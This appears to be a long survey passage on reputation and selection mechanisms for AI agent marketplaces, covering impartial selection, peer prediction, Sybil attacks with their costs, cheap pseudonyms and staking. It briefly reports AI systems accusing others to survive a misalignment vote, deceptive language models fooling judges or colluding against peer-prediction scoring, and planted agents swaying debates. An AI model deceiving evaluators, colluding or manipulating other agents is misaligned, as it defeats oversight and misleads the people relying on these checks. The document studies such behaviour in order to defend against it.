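A platform that only has to choose a few agents, not rank them all, has better options. A selection rule is *impartial* if an agent's chance of being chosen doesn't depend on its own votes. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) mentions a proposal to have AI systems vote on which of them are misaligned and destroy the ones that lose. An AI system at risk would have a strong reason to accuse others, so impartiality would be essential.

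Impartial rules that don't use randomness make bad mistakes. Holzman and Moulin showed that when each agent votes for one other and one must win, such a rule will sometimes choose an agent with no votes or reject one that everybody else voted for. *Sum of Us*, by Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), extends the problem to choosing any fixed number of agents, even when the platform keeps all but one.

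Three agents competing for two places are enough to see why. One agent must be left out when nobody votes; call it C. Suppose that A and B can each vote for C or abstain, which gives four possible cases and eight places to fill in all. C should get a place in the three cases where it has a vote, since nobody else has any. A's own vote can't affect whether A gets a place, so the cases where A is chosen come in pairs that differ only in A's vote. A therefore fills an even number of places, and so does B for the same reason. But C fills three of the eight places, which leaves five for A and B, and two even numbers can't add up to five.

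Alon and colleagues avoid this by splitting the agents at random and letting each half judge only the other. Take six agents that each vote for two others:

| Agent | Votes for | Votes received |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, E | 1 |
| B | E, F | 4 |
| C | B, D | 1 |
| D | B, E | 1 |
| E | B, F | 3 |
| F | A, C | 2 |

If there is one place and the platform simply counts votes, B wins. But E could tie for first by withdrawing its vote for B.

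Suppose the random split puts A, B and C in one half and D, E and F in the other. The platform ignores votes within each half. B gets two votes from the second half, more than A or C, and E gets two from the first half, more than D or F. A coin toss decides between B and E. E's vote for B can't affect whether E leads its own half or how the coin lands.

A different split can give a worse result. If A, B and E are in one half, B leads it, and F leads the other half with votes from B and E. F may then win the coin toss, even though E has more votes overall.

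There are ten ways to split six agents into two groups of three. Averaged over all ten, the winner has 3.2 votes, or 79% of B's four. If there are two places to fill, the platform can take the leader of each group without tossing a coin. The two winners together average 6.3 votes, or 90% of the best possible seven.

The worst-case guarantees are much lower. With one place to fill, the top agent has a 50% chance of being in the half that supplies the winner, and on average half its votes come from the other half. The winner's expected votes are therefore at least a quarter of the top agent's.

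Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, improved on this by having the platform go through the agents in random order. It keeps a provisional winner, which a later agent replaces if it does better on votes from agents earlier in the order. An agent's votes affect the result only once that agent can no longer win. This raises the guarantee to a half, which is the best possible. To see why, suppose two agents vote for each other, so one of them has at most a 50% chance of winning. If that agent withdraws its vote, its chance must stay the same, even though it is now the only agent that has received one.

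| Votes allowed, one place | Method | Guaranteed share of the top agent's votes | Limit for any impartial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Random halves | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Any number | Random order | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least one each | Random halves | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| At least one each | Random order | 7/12 | 3/4 |
| Exactly one each | Random order | 2/3 | 3/4 |

Alon and colleagues show that the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of places grows. A prediction of the best agent, perhaps from a language model that isn't competing, can also reduce the loss. In Cembrano and colleagues' rule, the platform puts the predicted agent last in the order, so that every vote for it can count. If everyone casts exactly one vote, the rule does as well as simple vote counting when the prediction is right and still guarantees half the top agent's votes when it is wrong.

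If the number of places isn't fixed, the platform may not need any of this. It could license every agent with at least three votes, which would admit B and E. An agent's votes don't count towards its own total, and it wouldn't be competing with others for a place, so it couldn't help itself by lying.

Impartiality protects only against agents that act alone. Alon and colleagues prove that a rule that chooses one of six agents and stops any pair from gaining by lying together can't guarantee more than a fifth of the top agent's votes. Picking an agent at random already guarantees a sixth.

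Favouritism is a related problem. Olckers and Walsh cite a field experiment in India in which entrepreneurs favoured friends and family when rating each other for loans. Agents on a platform could similarly vote for others with the same owner or strategy. If the platform splits agents at random into two halves and has each half judge the other, such agents will often judge each other. The platform should therefore put each owner's agents in the same half, and preferably also keep together agents that run the same model.

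### Paying raters for honest reports

An impartial rule removes a reason to lie but doesn't give agents a reason to vote carefully. Olckers and Walsh point out that an agent that can't affect its own chances of being chosen may as well vote at random. *Peer prediction* rewards raters for reports that help predict what other raters will report, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

Suppose that 70% of agents on a platform are good. A rater sees good work with probability 0.8 from a good agent and 0.3 from a bad one. Before checking, the rater expects good work with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. If the rater sees good work, the probability that the agent is good rises to 0.56 ÷ 0.65 = 0.86. A second honest rater will then report good work with probability 0.86 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.3 = 0.73. If the first rater sees bad work, the same calculation gives 0.50.

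In the method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, each rater only reports what they saw. The system works out what that report implies about the next one and applies a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that pays people most, on average, for stating their true probabilities. One such rule is

payment = 1 − (outcome − p)²

where the outcome is 1 if the second rater says "good" and 0 otherwise. The system sets p to 0.73 if the first rater says "good" and to 0.50 if they say "bad". If the second rater is honest, the first can expect these payments:

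| What the rater saw | Payment for saying "good" | Payment for saying "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Bad work | 0.70 | 0.75 |

In both rows, a rater earns more by reporting honestly. Paying raters only for agreeing with each other wouldn't have this effect. If 80% of agents were good, a rater who saw bad work would still put the probability of a favourable next report at 0.57, so calling the work good would give the best chance of agreement.

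The platform has to keep its probabilities up to date, though. Under this formula, a rater does best by choosing whichever value of p is closer to their real expectation, so they gain by saying "good" when that expectation is above about 0.62, the midpoint between 0.50 and 0.73. If the share of good agents rises to 90% but the platform keeps the old values, a rater who sees bad work expects a favourable second report with probability 0.66 and gains by calling the work "good".

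Careful checking also earns a rater very little extra. An honest rater earns 0.785 of the maximum payment on average, while one who says "good" without looking earns 0.766. If a check costs one cent, the maximum payment must be about 54 cents to make checking worthwhile, and an honest rater would then receive about 42 cents per rating. But the median payment on x402 is one cent. A platform could recover most of the money by charging raters a fixed fee, but some raters would then lose money on individual ratings.

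### When every rater says "good"

Honesty is an equilibrium of this system, meaning that no rater gains by lying if the others are honest. Always saying "good" is another equilibrium. If every other rater does this, a rater who also says "good" gets 0.93 and one who says "bad" gets 0.75, so nobody has a reason to change. Everyone also gets more than they would by being honest, and they don't have to check anything.

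The Stanford chapter describes a simpler form of this laziness in a study of students grading each other's work. Under one scoring rule, a student who gave everybody 80% could get an accuracy score of 96%. The researchers redesigned the rule to widen the gap between the scores for careful and lazy grading, and the grades became more accurate.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) builds on a remedy by Dasgupta and Ghosh that uses several ratings from each rater. A rater gains 1 point if they agree with another rater about the same agent, and loses 1 point if their report on a second agent matches the other rater's report on a third. If everybody always says "good", the gain and loss cancel out and everyone scores zero. In the example, honest raters agree about the same agent 65% of the time and match on different agents 54.5% of the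 time, so they earn 0.105 points on average. Raters would earn the same if they all swapped "good" and "bad", but no strategy earns more.

The simple version can fail when there are more than two grades, because a rater who gives four stars may expect others to give five. Shnayder and colleagues found that grades on a large online course platform didn't meet the simple version's conditions. Their version rewards any pair of grades that occurs together more often than chance would predict. Under it, no strategy earns a higher reward than honesty, and rating without looking always earns a lower one.

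These methods assume that raters care only about the payment. A rater that competes with the agent it rates may gain far more by sabotaging it than it loses in payments. Fischer and Klimm suggest combining impartial selection, which removes the reason to lie, with peer prediction, which gives agents a reason to be careful. How well this would work is still an open question.

Raters' reports can also predict each other well when nobody checks the work, for example if all the raters judge by how confident an agent's writing sounds. Raters that run the same model are especially likely to share such habits. Shnayder and colleagues discuss a partial solution: comparing a random sample of reports with the truth. A platform could do this by mixing in a few jobs that experts have already checked, without telling the raters which ones.

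Public ratings also make copying easy. Anyone can read the ratings in the ERC-8004 registry, so a rater could predict the next rating from the last few. A platform that pays for predictive reports should therefore hide the reports until all of them have been submitted, as Johnson's system does with votes.

### Scoring language models without an answer key

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is

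log(probability after reading its answer) − log(probability before)

If an answer raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. The expert doesn't have to know which answer is right. A well-informed answer should help to predict the others, including where weaker participants will go wrong. An answer that everyone always gives scores zero, because the expert could already predict it. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. With different beliefs, honesty is still close to an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts.

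In their main experiment, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using questions from 85 fields and no answer key. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model to judge the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

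They also tested how well each method could tell honest participants from ones instructed to deceive. Direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, presumably because the lies persuaded them. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. This could be useful to a platform whose agents are more capable than any judge it trusts. Peer prediction takes roughly twice as much computing as direct judging.

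The models were small by current standards, and the deceptive ones were following an instruction to deceive, not trying to beat the scoring system. Three of the four participants that produced the training answers were honest. If most participants told the same lie, that lie would predict the other answers well and score highly. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover only participants that lie alone, and that collusion needs further research.

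Direct judging remains common because it is simple, and researchers often try to reduce bias by hiding who wrote what. Tanugula and colleagues gave two AI judges anonymous plans in random order, so the judges couldn't favour a name or a position in the list. But both judges ran the same OpenAI model, and several of the competing systems also came from OpenAI. Hiding names wouldn't stop a judge from preferring a familiar style, and a second judge with the same preference wouldn't correct for it.

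## Fake raters and inflated scores

Peer prediction and impartial selection treat each rater as a separate party. In a *Sybil attack*, which John Douceur described in 2002, one party creates many identities and uses them to praise its own agents or mark down its rivals. The attack works against any score that treats the number of raters as evidence.

Software identities are easy to create. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, an average of roughly 88 agents each. Running many agents isn't fraud, but a platform that counts them as independent raters would give the average owner about 88 votes.

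### The price of a fake rating

An owner can get around ERC-8004's ban on rating their own agent by rating it from a newly funded wallet. Xiong and colleagues found that the median rating cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

If 100 is the highest rating and an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of perfect ratings it needs to reach an average of t is

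n × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t), rounded up

An agent with 10 ratings and an average of 80 must add 10 perfect ratings to reach 90, which would cost 2.7 cents on Base, though the median agent needed only one perfect rating.

The registry doesn't enforce a maximum of 100, so a plain average is even easier to manipulate in practice. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or a trimmed mean instead. An attacker must supply about half of all the ratings to control a median, but for this agent that means about 1,552 more ratings, which would cost only about $4 at Base's prices.

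They looked for real campaigns by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and flagging groups of reviewers with the same first funder.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | Rated agents with no other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

A shared funder doesn't prove fraud, since unrelated people can get their first money from the same service. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, repeating the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

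Some flagged ratings lowered agents' scores. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A buyer who ignored flagged reviewers on BNB Smart Chain or Base would have no ratings left for most of the rated agents.

### Three false identities on a PageRank graph

New identities should have little influence under PageRank, because they start with low scores. But they have some, and an attacker can add it up. In the earlier five-agent example, A tied for last place. Suppose A's owner creates three identities, S1, S2 and S3, which all vote for A. A also moves its own vote from C to S1. S2 and S3 have no supporters, so they score 0.2 each, and the other two scores depend on each other:

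A = 0.2 + 0.8 × (S1 + 0.2 + 0.2)

S1 = 0.2 + 0.8 × A

| Agent | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.89 |
| E | 2.16 | 1.80 |
| S1 | not yet created | 1.71 |
| D | 1.92 | 1.64 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A is now in first place, and each further identity that votes for it would add another 0.44.

False identities receive some of the random jumps that PageRank's imaginary visitor makes. EigenTrust avoids this by sending every jump to a trusted agent. Even then, a visitor who reaches A by following votes goes back and forth between A and S1 until the next jump. If the chance of jumping is 20% at each step, each arrival gives the pair five visits on average.

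### Cheng and Friedman's theorem

A better formula wouldn't stop fake raters from inflating scores as long as it treats all identities alike. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no *symmetric* reputation function is safe from Sybil attacks, apart from trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score. A function is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of votes, not on the agents' names.

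The proof idea is that an attacker can copy the whole network. A's owner creates five identities and has them vote for one another in the same pattern as the five original agents. The copies of A and B vote for the copy of C, which votes for the copy of E, and so on. The copy of E is in exactly the same position as E, so a symmetric function must give both the same score. A's owner, whose agent started in last place, now controls one that ties for first. This works on any network because no one can tell from the votes which half is real.

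### Trust from a chosen starting point

Cheng and Friedman also described a defense that measures trust along paths from a chosen starting agent. An attacker can copy the starting agent's votes but can't make the platform start from the copy.

One such measure, *maximum flow*, treats trust like water in pipes, where each link between two agents can carry a limited amount. Suppose the platform starts from a trusted agent that extends 5 units of trust to agent G and 4 to agent H. G extends 2 units to an attacker, and H extends 1. The attacker creates a thousand identities and declares a million units of trust between each pair.

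Everything that reaches these identities must pass through the links from G and H, which carry 2 + 1 = 3 units. The thousand identities can receive at most 3 units in total, or 0.003 each if they share equally, and the links they declare among themselves don't raise that total.

But the platform must calculate the flow to all the identities together. If it scores them one at a time, each can receive the full 3 units, for a total of 3,000. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that maximum flow passes Cheng and Friedman's test because no false identity can outscore the attacker. Yet many identities with moderate scores can still collect a lot of work between them.

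Whoever chooses the starting point also gains power over the scores. If the platform chooses it, agents far from those the platform favors will score low. If each buyer starts from their own contacts, nobody has that power, but a buyer without contacts gets no scores. In both cases, an excellent new agent that nobody has vouched for scores zero, just like a false identity.

### SumUp's limit on bogus votes

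*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Rating*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, presents SumUp, a system that uses maximum flow to count votes on websites. It counts only votes that can reach a trusted vote collector through links between users who trust each other. If each link carries one vote, an attacker with ten links from honest users can get at most ten bogus votes counted, however many accounts it creates.

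That rule would also block most honest votes. Many people have only a few links, and a collector with three links could receive only three votes. SumUp therefore lets the links near the collector carry more votes. The collector hands out a fixed number of tickets, and each user who receives some keeps one and passes the rest outwards. A link can carry one vote plus one for each ticket that passed along it, so links beyond the reach of the tickets can carry only one.

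In a well-connected network of a million users with 1,000 tickets, a randomly placed attacker has at least a 99.9% chance of being outside the widened area. Out there, each link from an honest user lets the attacker cast one bogus vote. An attacker near the collector can cast more. SumUp responds by narrowing the links that carried votes the collector later rejected.

In tests on real social networks, SumUp collected more than 80% of honest votes when the number of voters stayed within the ticket limit. It also found hundreds of suspicious articles among those the news site Digg had marked as popular. Tran and colleagues checked a sample by hand and concluded that at least half showed strong evidence of an attack.

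SumUp depends on trust being hard to win, since people have to put effort into relationships. AI agents make trust easier to win, because one owner can start thousands of agents that chat politely and do small jobs well until honest users trust them. The limit per link still holds, but the attacker can get many more links. False accounts are also harder to detect by their behaviour when a language model can give each one its own writing style.

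An attacker may not need many false identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes research by Cui and Du in which a few controlled agents joined a debate and used confident arguments to pull the others towards a chosen answer. Honest agents persuaded this way would pass on the attacker's opinion through links that others rightly trust.

### Trust measured in money

Money is still scarce when identities and conversation are easy to produce. Ramji and colleagues built Anduin, a system that uses x402 payment records to rate new sellers. It follows payments from a buyer to a seller the buyer already uses, then to that seller's other customers, and finally to the new seller.

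Suppose you have paid a seller $4. A second customer has paid that seller and a new one $8 each, and a third customer has paid them $1 each. Plain maximum flow rates the new seller at 4, because the rating can't exceed the $4 you paid. This limit produced many tied ratings, so Anduin's preferred version multiplies your $4 by the number of customers the two sellers share. They share two customers, so the rating rises to 8.

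An attacker can pay its own seller for almost nothing, because it gets the money back. But it can appear on your route only if it also pays a seller it doesn't own. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars this way can't get a rating above m, however many identities it uses.

They tested several rules on 813 buyers who later tried a new seller. The table shows how often each rule ranked that seller first and what an attacker would have to pay to rank high on every buyer's list.

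| Rule | Next seller ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Amount spent by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Anduin, plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, preferred version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The preferred version predicts about as well as counting shared customers and costs 23 times as much to fool. Counting buyers looks safe at the top of the table only because the leading seller had so many, and fooling it costs much less a few places lower. Sellers score higher on both the Coinbase and Binance indexes when they have many different buyers. At the average fee of 1.7 cents that Ramji and colleagues use, 500 payments from 200 wallets would cost a dishonest seller about $8.50, plus the money needed to fund the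 wallets.

Anduin's protection has limits too. The largest spender among the 813 buyers had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach first place on that buyer's list for $291. The attacker's money also buys real services, so an attacker with a use for them loses less. The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the sellers the buyer already uses, but an attacker could violate that assumption by first selling the buyer something cheap and good.

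New sellers have no rating until a customer with the right connections pays them. Even with 90 days of records, the buyer's next seller was missing from the list 9% of the time. The test also covers a small and unusual group, since only 813 of 136,646 buyers both returned within 30 days and tried an established seller they had not used before.

*AgentValve* uses trust as a spending limit instead of a ranking. Each payment reserves some trust along the path from buyer to seller. Neutral or good feedback releases it, and bad feedback uses it up permanently. The total amount at risk therefore can't exceed the trust that honest agents have extended to the attacker, and it stayed within that limit in tests with up to 10,000 false identities.

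An attacker could also pose as a buyer and leave bad feedback to use up honest agents' trust. It must first pay honest sellers, and the damage can't exceed a fixed multiple of what it pays. But authorising a typical payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is too much for the median x402 payment of one cent.

### Agents that trade work

Some systems keep a tally of work instead of using money. In a file-sharing network, users who have uploaded more can get priority when they download, and agents could share computing time in the same way. Seuken, Tang and Parkes (2010), in *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems*, explain that such a tally differs from ordinary ratings because a report that B worked for A raises B's score and lowers A's.

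False identities are especially useful here, since each one can spend its own credit. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, proved that a tally can't prevent Sybil attacks if it meets four conditions:

- Agents with no recorded work don't affect anyone else's score.
- Scores don't depend on agents' names.
- A single report from a known agent can be enough to raise a stranger's score.
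- Nobody gains by misreporting the work they did or received.

Suppose agent J has worked for agent I and now reports that a stranger, K, did ten hours of work for J. If agent I agrees to work for K because of this report, it must also agree when J makes the same report about a false identity, because it knew nothing about either of them before. The false identity gets work without having done any, and J can repeat this with a new one.

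Stannat and colleagues objected that J had to work for I to get its reports believed. Once that work is counted as part of the attacker's effort, the proof no longer shows that the attacker's gain can grow without limit relative to its effort. Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction.

But the impossibility result applies again if adding a second false identity never lowers the first one's score, because J's original work can then support any number of identities. If J worked ten hours and each of 100 identities receives ten hours of work, J gets 1,000 hours in return for ten.

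A tally can avoid this by making all the agents that J vouches for share a fixed amount of credit, as the thousand identities earlier had to share 3 units. But honest agents that J truthfully recommends must share it too, so some get less than they earned. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, found a similar trade-off. A system can't limit an attacker's gain if it fully trusts everyone a trusted agent recommends. With a weaker form of this trust, it can limit the gain but not eliminate it.

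### MeritRank's three-way trade-off

*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) suggests that every reputation system must give up one of three things: covering any kind of contribution, working without a trusted authority, and resisting Sybil attacks.

| Approach | Covers any contribution | Needs no trusted authority | Resists Sybil attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted party keeps the scores | yes | no | yes |
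| Participants prove their work cryptographically | no | yes | yes |
| Participants rate each other | yes | yes | no |

They support this conjecture with examples but do not prove it. Anduin fits the pattern fairly well, since it needs no central authority and makes attacks expensive, but its only information comes from payments.

MeritRank lets participants rate each other and is designed to limit what false identities can gain. In its model, an imaginary visitor starts from a trusted point and stops with a fixed probability at each step. If that probability is 40%, the first false identity in a chain behind an attacker gets 0.6 times the attacker's score, the second gets 0.36 times, the third gets 0.216 times, and so on. The chain's total score can't exceed 1.5 times the attacker's own, however long the chain is.

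MeritRank also lowers the score of any agent that its random walks nearly always reach through the same intermediary. This usually penalizes false identities, but it also penalizes honest newcomers who have only one sponsor.

Nasrulin and colleagues simulated attacks on 153 weeks of forum activity from MakerDAO, an organisation whose members jointly run a cryptocurrency project. Both measures limited the gain from 50 false identities. Giving less weight to old feedback increased the gain, because the attacker could create new identities every week while honest members' older ratings faded. Cairn's rapid discounting of old ratings could have the same weakness.

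### Linking identities to their owners

A platform could also try to count each owner only once. Xiong and colleagues recommend grouping reviewers by their original funder or by a verified identity, then limiting each group's total influence. The ban on rating your own agent would cover the whole group. Grouping by funder requires no identity documents, but a careful attacker can fund each wallet from a different source. Unrelated reviewers with the same funder would also share one reviewer's influence.

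*Proof of personhood* is stricter, because an issuer certifies that each account belongs to a different human. It would also support earlier mechanisms that depend on knowing which agents share an owner, such as having owners rank their own models.

Linking all of a person's agents to one identity could seriously harm privacy, because ratings and payments on a blockchain are public and could reveal what that person buys and from whom. Cryptographic credentials can hide the person's name while still preventing duplicates. But somebody still has to check each person once, which excludes people who lack accepted documents or refuse a biometric scan. Checking people also doesn't cover companies, which own many of the agents, and some people would rent out their credentials.

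Ramji and colleagues add that such a credential shows who someone is but not whether their service is good, and that identity standards for humans suit software agents poorly. A platform could therefore let anyone rate a seller they have paid, and limit the rating's influence by the amount. It could ask for proof of ownership only for decisions where payments are a poor guide, such as who gets a vote on minimum standards.

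## Abandoning a bad reputation for a new identity

A low score deters an owner only if the owner can't drop it. Limits on fake raters don't prevent this, because an owner needs only one new identity to abandon a bad name. Economists call a name that can be replaced for free a *cheap pseudonym*.

### Why newcomers pay for free names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how free names affect cooperation. In its model, players meet at random each round and play the earlier prisoner's dilemma with every payoff reduced by 1. Mutual cooperation therefore gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players.

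If names are permanent, a simple norm is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the norm in the previous round. A player who defects gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, when its partner defects in return. This deters any player with at least a 50% chance of still being in the game by then.

If players can change names freely, a defector can come back as a newcomer, and others will trust it again. The players could agree that everyone will defect forever after the first defection, which would make cheating pointless. But then one malicious player, or one person who hits the wrong key, ends cooperation for everybody, and in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

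A sturdier norm is "paying your dues", in which veterans sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. Suppose 10% of players leave after each round. A cheat who returns under a new name loses 2 on meeting a veteran who collects dues. On meeting another newcomer it loses 1, because it could have collected dues itself under its old name. To cancel the gain of 1 from cheating, veterans must collect dues with a probability x such that

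0.9 × x × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1

where the first 0.9 is the chance that the cheat is still in the game. The answer is about 58%. An honest newcomer then averages −0.05 in its first round, while a veteran averages 1.06. Payoffs across the whole population are about 5% below their maximum.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where mistakes are rare but do happen, no norm does noticeably better than one that transfers payoffs from newcomers to veterans. Veterans must be better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and change their names, and a transfer creates that gap with the smallest total loss. Restricting newcomers to small jobs loses more overall, because nobody gains what the newcomers lose. The loss also grows with turnover, and would be 11% if 20% of players left after each round. This is a worry for markets where owners frequently start and stop agents.

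Real markets impose dues on newcomers by treating them worse than established participants. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. The Cairn service built by Chard and colleagues leaves agents out of its recommendations while confidence in them is below 0.3. Two recent ratings are enough to pass that limit, so the dues for a replacement identity are low. The language models in CoopEval imposed no dues, since they trusted strangers more than partners who had just cooperated.

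### Names that cannot be replaced

With an entry fee, newcomers would pay their dues in money, but one fee rarely suits everyone. Suppose again that 10% of players leave each round, and that rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. The fee must exceed 111 to stop a rich player from cheating for a gain of 1. Poor players would never pay that, because they can expect to earn at most 10 from the whole game. If the fee were low enough for poor players, rich players could cheat in every round and buy a new name each time.

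Friedman and Resnick's own proposal is a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. An intermediary gives each person at most one for each market, without learning which identifier the person uses. They explain the method with envelopes and carbon paper:

1. You write your new name on a letter, seal it in an envelope with carbon paper, and sign the outside with your real name.
2. The intermediary checks that you have never had an identifier for this market and signs the envelope. The signature goes through the carbon paper onto the letter.
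3. You open the envelope and show people the signed letter.

Encryption can do the same electronically. People may still use replaceable names, but everyone distrusts those names, so choosing a permanent one is a promise not to abandon a bad reputation. Honest newcomers with permanent names don't have to pay dues. The intermediary could still guess who owns a name if it appears soon after the intermediary signs an envelope, so people should wait a random time before using theirs.

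Someone also has to decide how many marketplaces one identifier covers. If it covers all of them, a fraud in one is visible in the others, but so is everything else the owner does. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a seller of sex toys who also sells children's toys and would rather keep the two businesses separate.

China has built a related system for agents, due to launch as a national service in the third quarter of 2026. As He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, it ties an agent to a verified person without telling buyers who that person is. The Ministry of Public Security knows only the person, and the State Information Center, a separate government body, knows only the agent. A legal authority can identify the owner only by compelling both to disclose what they know. He, Shan and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that nothing technical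 stops a state from doing so.

The Chinese system makes owners traceable but doesn't make agents' names permanent. It verifies each person once and lets them link as many agents as they like. An owner could therefore drop a badly rated agent and link a new one without buyers seeing the connection. The system is also voluntary, and a fraudster could pay someone else to act as the official owner.

A set of Chinese national standards for connecting AI agents gives them "digital ID cards" (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). By July 2026, more than 2,000 agents in key industries had received identity codes (Wang and Xia, 2026, *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*).

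### A better reputation gives more to steal

Even when a new name is expensive, a good reputation can make cheating more attractive. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that can run off with what customers entrust to it. Its volume of business depends on the two parts of reputation described earlier, level and maturity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simulations, volume is the square root of level times maturity, so an agent with an excellent score but a very short record attracts little work.

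In each period, the agent chooses between two actions:

- *Stay honest.* The agent earns a fee on its volume and decides how much effort to put into quality. Good work raises its level, and more business raises its maturity.
- *Steal.* The agent takes a share of its current volume and pays a fixed cost to re-establish itself. It then restarts in a penalised state, with either a new identity or a damaged old one.

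Suppose the agent can steal half its volume, honest work pays a 5% fee, and re-establishing itself costs 10.

| Volume | One period of honest fees | One theft, minus the reset cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 40 |

Counting only the current period, stealing benefits the agent once its volume exceeds about 22. If volume rises fivefold, so do the fees and the amount it can steal, while the reset cost stays the same. A better reputation is therefore worth more to keep, but it also gives the agent more to steal. A platform that sends its most valuable work to the highest scorers may be sending it to the agents that would gain most from a single theft.

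The model applies best to agents that hold clients' money. A seller on x402 that takes a one-cent payment and delivers nothing gains very little from each victim.

### How large a stake has to be

A platform can require a stake and take it away if the agent steals, which is called *slashing*. In the model, the stake is a fraction s of the agent's volume. Suppose that tying up this money costs the owner 2% of it per period, because it could be earning a return elsewhere. At a volume of 100, the two choices give

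theft = 50 − 100s − 10

honesty = 5 − 2s

Theft pays more whenever 40 − 100s is greater than 5 − 2s, which means that s is below 35 ÷ 98, or about 0.36. In general,

threshold = (stealable share − fee − reset cost ÷ maximum volume) ÷ (1 − cost rate of the stake)

With the numbers above, this is (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1) ÷ 0.98, or about 0.36, so an agent with a full volume of 100 would have to deposit about 36.

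Reducing what an agent can steal may be cheaper than raising the stake. Gatta and colleagues mention ERC-8183, a proposed standard that holds the client's payment in escrow until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. If escrow cut the share an agent could steal from 50% to 20%, the threshold would fall from 36% to about 5%.

The formula assumes that the platform notices every theft. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing agents, gives a lower chance of detection for work that has the right format but the wrong meaning: 33% to 67% when three agents do the same job and two must agree, and 70% to 90% when a person reviews the work. A simple check that a file hasn't changed would almost never catch this kind of fraud. In the example, if the platform caught half of all thefts and undetected thieves paid no reset cost, the threshold would rise from 36% to 83%. If it caught one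 in three, the stake would have to exceed the agent's entire volume.

### When the agent thinks ahead

The threshold is only a benchmark, because it compares one theft with one period of honest work, and an honest agent also keeps its future business. The table compares a theft with all future fees at a volume of 100, assuming no stake and a reputation that changes very slowly. It leaves out anything a thief later earns under its new identity.

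| Value of next period's income compared with the same income now | All honest fees | One theft | Effect of a better reputation on the temptation to steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 40 | increases it |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | none |
| 95% | 100 | 40 | reduces it |

The last column depends on whether stealing a unit of volume once is worth more than collecting the fee on it forever. At 90%, a permanent 5% fee is worth 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5, exactly the share that the agent can steal. The outcome therefore depends on how patient the agent is, and agents with frequent customers have more reason to be patient because their next income comes sooner.

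In one simulation, Gatta and colleagues let agents steal 70% of their volume and set the fee at 6%, the reset cost at 5% of maximum volume and the cost rate of the stake at 3%. Agents valued next period's income at 90% of the same income now. The one-period formula requires a stake of 61% to prevent theft. Under the paper's formula for slowly changing reputations, an agent without a stake steals once it reaches about 45% of the maximum volume, and a stake of 8% prevents theft at every volume. A platform that used the one-period formula would therefore demand nearly eight times the necessary stake.

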